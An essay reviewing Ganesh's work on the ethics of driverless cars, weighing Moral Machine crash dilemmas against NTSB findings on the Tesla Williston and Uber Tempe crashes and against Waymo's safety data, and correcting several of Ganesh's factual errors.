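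In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, answer their critics better than the survey itself does. They concede that trolley dilemmas lack realism, but call them "the unrealistic discrete version of a very real dilemma" that appears in the statistics. Lin defends thought experiments as a way to isolate one consideration, whereas they make a claim about ordinary traffic. Rahwan told the British magazine Prospect that a car's position in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, can change the risks for cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

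Suppose a car's software for overtaking cyclists comes in two versions, again with invented figures. In 100 million overtakings, cars that pass close to the cyclist kill six cyclists and one passenger. Cars that leave more room drive nearer to the oncoming traffic, and they kill two cyclists and three passengers. The second version saves two lives overall, but two more passengers die. Whoever chooses the software decides how to divide the danger between cyclists and passengers, even though no car ever picks a victim.

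This is a good answer to people who dismiss crash dilemmas as too rare to matter. It answers much less of Ganesh's critique, which never depended on rarity. If anything, it confirms that Bonnefon and colleagues see the ethics of driving as a statistical matter. But Ganesh conflates two meanings of "statistical". Bonnefon and colleagues mean the pattern of deaths over many journeys, which would exist even if people did all the driving. Ganesh takes them to mean that data sets and computer vision now define what is real. Any traffic authority has to divide risk between road users, and doing so openly seems better than leaving it to each driver's temper.

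Still, the overtaking example makes the Moral Machine look less useful. The software needs no information about the cyclist's age, fitness or income. People's choices between deaths that are certain to happen are also weak evidence of how they would divide very small risks. Ganesh's complaint about what the framing hides still applies, because comparing two ways of overtaking leaves out other options, such as waiting behind the cyclist or building a separate cycle lane.

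### From the car to the street

Finally, Ganesh argues that to act on the preferences the website collected, a car would have to know which people around it are old, fit or rich. Ganesh asks how much data an algorithm would need about each of us to judge us correctly, and what would happen to people it misjudged or failed to recognise. Ganesh draws on the Belgian legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy, whose term "algorithmic governmentality" describes turning people's movements, choices and preferences into data to direct their behaviour.

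*What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* compares driverless cars to Ganesh's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot handle the layout and floors of a 1920s Berlin apartment. The Roomba works where people have arranged their rooms to suit it, and Ganesh expects driverless cars to require similar changes to cities.

That may well happen, but the Moral Machine would have little to do with it. A driverless car has to tell pedestrians from cyclists to drive at all, whether or not anyone has asked the public whom it should hit. In Ganesh's main example of misrecognition in this part of the dissertation, Facebook's partly automated moderation flagged a famous photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam as child nudity. The example shows that a wrong label can do harm, but it does not connect an ethics survey to how a city treats its pedestrians.

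In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". To find the right rule, we therefore have to ask what the world would be like if every car followed it, not what one driver should do once. If cars always swerved away from children and towards the elderly, Jaques writes, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars spared pedestrians in the road by swerving onto the pavement, everyone would have a reason to walk in the road. A rule against protecting jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

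The car park example is exaggerated because the rule would apply only when a car could not stop, and a slow car with working brakes usually can. But even a rule for rare crashes would put the extra danger on the same people every time, and they could change where they walk in response. This gives Ganesh's idea of computational governance a mechanism that researchers could investigate.

Jaques's approach also includes choices that the website left out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clear lines of sight. For the hard cases that remain, Jaques suggests that the right rule may involve chance, since it seems unfair to decide in advance who will lose. Like Himmelreich, Jaques thinks that the subject is policy and that engineers and governments still have a practical question to answer.

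### The fan and value alignment

Ganesh's wider doubts about value alignment are easiest to see in *Ethical Things*, the artwork with a fan that selects whom to cool. Its designers were responding to the trolley problem and the Moral Machine. *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* points out that the online workers who settle the fan's hard cases have no stake in where it turns. Visitors to the Moral Machine were in much the same position, judging strangers in situations that would not affect them.

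The artwork shows two problems. Somebody has to choose which facts about a person the machine uses, and religion and education are irrelevant to who needs cooling. Somebody also has to decide whose answer counts when people disagree. An ordinary swivelling fan avoids both problems by cooling each person in turn, much like the equal-treatment option that Bigman and Gray added to their survey.

Ganesh doubts that value alignment can work for a whole city, partly because people's values conflict. The book's example of failure is Google's Gemini, which generated images of a female pope and Black Nazis after its developers tried to correct for bias. This shows that a crude correction can go wrong in an unforeseen context, but it is weak evidence against value alignment in general, because people could easily recognise the error and ask Google to fix it.

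Researchers have taken up the Moral Machine's method more than carmakers have. In 2025, Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto gave its dilemmas to 52 language models and compared the answers with those of the website's human visitors. Among models with openly available weights, the larger ones tended to answer more like people, but updates to a model did not reliably bring its answers closer to the visitors'. Such a test measures agreement with the visitors, including with any bias they had in favour of the rich, and treats their average answers as the standard for a machine's moral judgement. This is close to what Ganesh meant by ground truth.

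*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective decision-making, represents each of 137 countries as a single voter with 24 numerical weights learned from the Moral Machine data. In one experiment, these voters judge 10,000 pairs of outcomes. The outcomes are made of random numbers between −1 and 1, which stand for the moral features of the groups a car might hit.

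## Real crashes and the people and systems behind the car

Crash dilemmas assume that a car's software has already identified everyone it might hit, but in the real crashes Ganesh examines, the software failed to do this. Ganesh's dissertation lists four fatal crashes, three involving Teslas and one involving an Uber test car, and concentrates on two that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated in detail. The NTSB looks for causes and recommends safety measures but does not assign legal blame.

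### The Tesla crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The driver of the Tesla, Joshua Brown, had switched on Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features that kept the car in its lane and at a chosen speed. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph. The crash tore off the car's roof and killed Brown.

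Autopilot needed a person to supervise it, and the car checked for one by measuring the force of hands on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected Brown's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Brown received seven warnings to hold the wheel and could clear each one by briefly doing so. Tesla said in its manual that the steering feature was only for roads with entry and exit ramps, but the software allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on this highway, where trucks could turn across the traffic.

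The NTSB concluded that the truck driver had failed to give way and that Brown was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had allowed this overreliance. The truck driver received a traffic citation.

Ganesh's accounts of this crash contain several errors. In 2017, Ganesh wrote that a "test driver" had been watching a Harry Potter film, but Brown owned the car and was travelling between two jobs. The truck driver told the Associated Press that he had heard the film playing. Investigators found no evidence that Brown was using any device, although damage made the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive. Ganesh's dissertation omits the film but still calls Brown a test driver, and adds that the car mistook the white trailer for the "early morning sky" and that Brown ignored alerts to take over. The crash happened at 4:36 p.m.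 The alerts came earlier in the trip and were about keeping his hands on the wheel, and the car never warned him about the truck. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. It did not find that the software mistook the trailer for sky.

These corrections make Ganesh's case stronger. Brown was a customer using Autopilot on a road where Tesla let him use it, whereas a test driver who watched a film at work would plainly have neglected his job. The NTSB named much the same causes after a Tesla went under another trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, and added Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

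### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Ganesh describes the car as being in "Auto-pilot mode", but Uber's system, unlike Tesla's Autopilot, was designed to do all the driving on a mapped 11-mile loop. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed.

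The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
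| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

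Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

The effect of Uber's braking limit can be roughly estimated from the car's stopping distance, which is *v*²/(2*a*) for a car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a*. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was some 22 metres from Herzberg. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres to stop, so the software treated the collision as unavoidable. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more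 slowly.

Other safeguards were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking for when Uber's own system was driving. It had recently stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether the remaining employee was watching the road. Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before letting them test.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. That contradicts Ganesh's claim that it was "near-impossible" for a person to intervene, though Uber had arranged the work so that one person had to stay alert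 for hours while almost nothing happened.

Ganesh writes that a court found Vasquez guilty of negligent homicide, but in September 2020, when Ganesh was writing, prosecutors had only charged Vasquez. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. Ganesh is right that only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

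Neither crash forced anyone to choose a victim, since braking in time would have been better for everybody. But long before Herzberg stepped into the road, engineers at Uber had accepted slower reactions to real hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms. That choice about risk is closer to the statistical trade-offs that Bonnefon and colleagues describe than to a trolley case. A safety review might have revealed it, but a survey about whom to sacrifice would not have.

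### The irony of autonomy

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person loses skill from practising less, but has to take over in the situations the designers could not automate, which are usually the hardest.

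Ganesh's irony of autonomy extends this to cars and to workers whom the passengers never see. Ganesh borrows the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when the car fails. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in the same way a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure of the larger system.

On a test drive near Philadelphia in March 2018, Ganesh saw how awkward the supervisor's job was. Tuhina Raman, a doctor, was considering a Tesla for her long commute. Autopilot switched off whenever she gripped the wheel firmly. If she held it lightly, the system stayed on until it did something that alarmed her and she grabbed the wheel, switching it off again. "It's like you have to learn to drive all over again!" she said. One drive with a beginner proves little about experienced owners, who may instead trust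 the system too much, as Brown did.

The idea of a supervised autopilot comes from aviation, and so does much of Ganesh's evidence about blame. Elish and Tim Hwang found that pilots were still held responsible for accidents even as cockpits became more automated. The historian Peter Galison found that accident investigators waver between blaming people and equipment, because the causes extend beyond the last action to the habits of whole organisations. Ganesh also cites Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. NASA had known about the weakness for more than a year. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way engineers and managers gradually came to accept a risk that their own standards should have ruled out.

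Vaughan's account fits Uber well, because the company removed one safeguard after another without properly assessing what would happen if the last one failed. The case supports Ganesh's broader conclusion less well, because investigators can be useful without finding a single culprit. Ganesh says they never find one in aviation, and suggests that accountability for driverless cars may be even harder to establish. In Tempe, the NTSB named several causes and made recommendations about most of them, and Uber changed its software, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators in real time.

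Ganesh also points out where the comparison breaks down. Airlines put trained professionals in charge of their automation, whereas Tesla sold Brown a car.

### Labels, maps and streets

Much of the work behind the car takes place far from the road. Image-recognition software learns from pictures in which people have marked pedestrians, vehicles and signs. Technology companies pay workers in countries such as Kenya and India low wages to do this, and internet users do some of it for free when they pick out storefronts in a grid of photographs to prove they are human. Ganesh calls this work heteromation, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term for the hidden human labour that an apparently automatic system depends on. The transport researcher Noah Goodall told Ganesh that a car in difficulty might one day "patch in crowd workers from Pakistan or wherever" to interpret what its cameras showed.

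People do label images for self-driving cars, but the connection between their work and the crashes is weak. Ganesh suggests that a badly labelled image may lie behind a crash, but the NTSB found nothing of the kind. In Tempe the decisive faults were in how Uber's software tracked objects and when it braked, both of which Uber's own engineers had designed. The case for paying image labellers properly does not depend on whether their mistakes cause crashes. It is also unclear why their work makes autonomy ironic, since nobody thinks a lift is less automatic because mechanics maintain it. The irony matters most where a company conceals the workers or blames them for things they could not control.

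Maps are another hidden dependency of driverless cars. Ganesh describes a measure that the driving-technology company Mobileye calls "time to reflect reality", the delay between a change in the street and its appearance on the cars' maps. When roadworks begin, for example, the map is wrong until it is updated. Some companies try to shorten the delay by having every car record the road for all the others, which turns private cars into surveying equipment. An accurate map did not help Herzberg, however, because maps don't show people crossing the road.

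Ganesh expects companies and governments to adapt the surroundings as well. Sven Beiker, an automotive engineer in California, said the right question was where driverless cars would arrive, not when, and suggested airports because little there is unpredictable. The consulting firm KPMG has already ranked countries by their readiness for the cars, based partly on measures like mobile coverage and "change readiness". The Netherlands scored 27.73 and India 6.14. Ganesh observes that a quality like change readiness is harder to quantify than the number of charging stations.

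The road in Tempe where Herzberg died is a small example that Ganesh does not use. Its median had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk, next to signs forbidding people to cross. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs. This probably made pedestrians safer from human drivers too. But the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and the city discouraged people from walking there, much as American cities did when they first dealt with jaywalkers.

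### What Ganesh proposes

In the final chapter of her dissertation, Ganesh argues that ethics in this field is "really about industrial accountability". She calls for stricter rules on public testing, and for insurance and social protection for test drivers and for owners who have little control over their cars. She also wants carmakers to be accountable for how their suppliers develop and test image-recognition software. She borrows the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones's idea of a "policy knot", which would tie the law to how people design and use a system, instead of treating the human as a part added at the end.

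Most of these proposals identify who needs protecting but not how to protect them. Ganesh does not say who would pay for a test driver's insurance or whether it would cover criminal defence, which was what Vasquez needed. The questions about data workers also go unanswered, though the comparison with gig workers who have organised suggests one approach. The NTSB's recommendations on testing were much more specific. It asked Arizona to require an application from every company, including a plan for inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate it before issuing a permit. It also asked the federal government to make safety self-assessments compulsory and to review them. These measures would achieve much of what Ganesh wants.

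Ganesh's proposals about ethics itself are more abstract. Ganesh borrows an "ethics of care", which puts duties to people ahead of classifying them as threats, from Peter Asaro's work on autonomous weapons and predictive policing. On a road, this could mean starting with what a slow walker needs in order to cross. Ganesh doesn't give this example, but suggests starting with public transport needs, energy use and the requirements of disabled people. Ganesh also proposes practices that a company could adopt quickly, such as documenting its data sets and imagining, before releasing a product, how it might fail. These practices come from work on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

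Ganesh takes "refusal" from the philosopher Ramon Amaro, who writes of a "right of refusal to representation" by computer systems. In Ganesh's example, face recognition, scholars and activists have asked why people of colour, long monitored with the help of digital systems, would want the software to recognise them better. Ganesh adds that nobody can ensure the police will not use it. Refusing to be recognised can preserve some of a pedestrian's privacy, but it works badly in traffic because, as Ganesh acknowledges, a car may kill someone it fails to detect. Refusal makes more sense when a community collectively declines to host a test. Ganesh mentions a precedent in Toronto, where a "smart city" project by a sister company of Google ended after organised opposition.

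### Cars with nobody at the wheel

In October 2020, Waymo opened its driverless taxi service near Phoenix to the public. In a dissertation submitted eight months later, Ganesh repeatedly wrote that fully autonomous cars did not exist yet. But Ganesh also correctly predicted there that driverless cars would appear first in restricted areas and as taxis.

These taxis weaken the irony of autonomy, because the company cannot blame a driver for looking at a phone when nobody is in the driver's seat. People still help remotely. Waymo's cars can send questions to remote staff when the software has trouble with a situation, and the company says these workers give advice but do not steer. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of them were in the Philippines. Goodall's remark about crowd workers in Pakistan was therefore a fairly good forecast, and the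 remote workers' pay, training and legal position are now practical questions.

The strongest reply to Ganesh is that attention to failures can obscure the deaths that automation prevents. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same four cities. They took the human rates from police crash data, adjusted them for the kinds of streets Waymo uses, and corrected for unreported injury crashes. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 85% figure is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%.

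Waymo's own researchers produced these figures, and the human baseline is an estimate, but the differences are too large to dismiss for those reasons. The cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths, because at the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than one death over that distance. The results apply only to Waymo's cars on the streets where it operates, not to Tesla's Autopilot or Uber's test car.

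Ganesh is right to distrust the US road safety agency's claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, an older argument for automation. The study behind the claim recorded the last failure before each crash, and its author warned against treating that failure as the cause. Like a trolley case, the figure focuses on the final second and leaves out the road and the vehicle. Waymo's data are better evidence because they compare actual outcomes.

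Cars with good average safety records can still have particular faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The following month one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child had minor injuries. Federal regulators opened an investigation. The crash was close to the example in Ganesh's Karlsruhe lecture, and the practical questions were how fast a car should pass a school and why someone had parked there.

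Courts have also begun to consider the carmaker's responsibility as well as the driver's. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The Tesla, on Autopilot, ran through a junction while the driver was reaching for his phone, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The verdict contradicts Ganesh's statement that the human is "inevitably" held accountable, but it does not establish a general rule, because Tesla had won earlier trials over Autopilot crashes. That December, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misled consumers. Ganesh had pointed out in 2017 that the name suggested the machine was in control, although under Tesla's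 terms the driver was.
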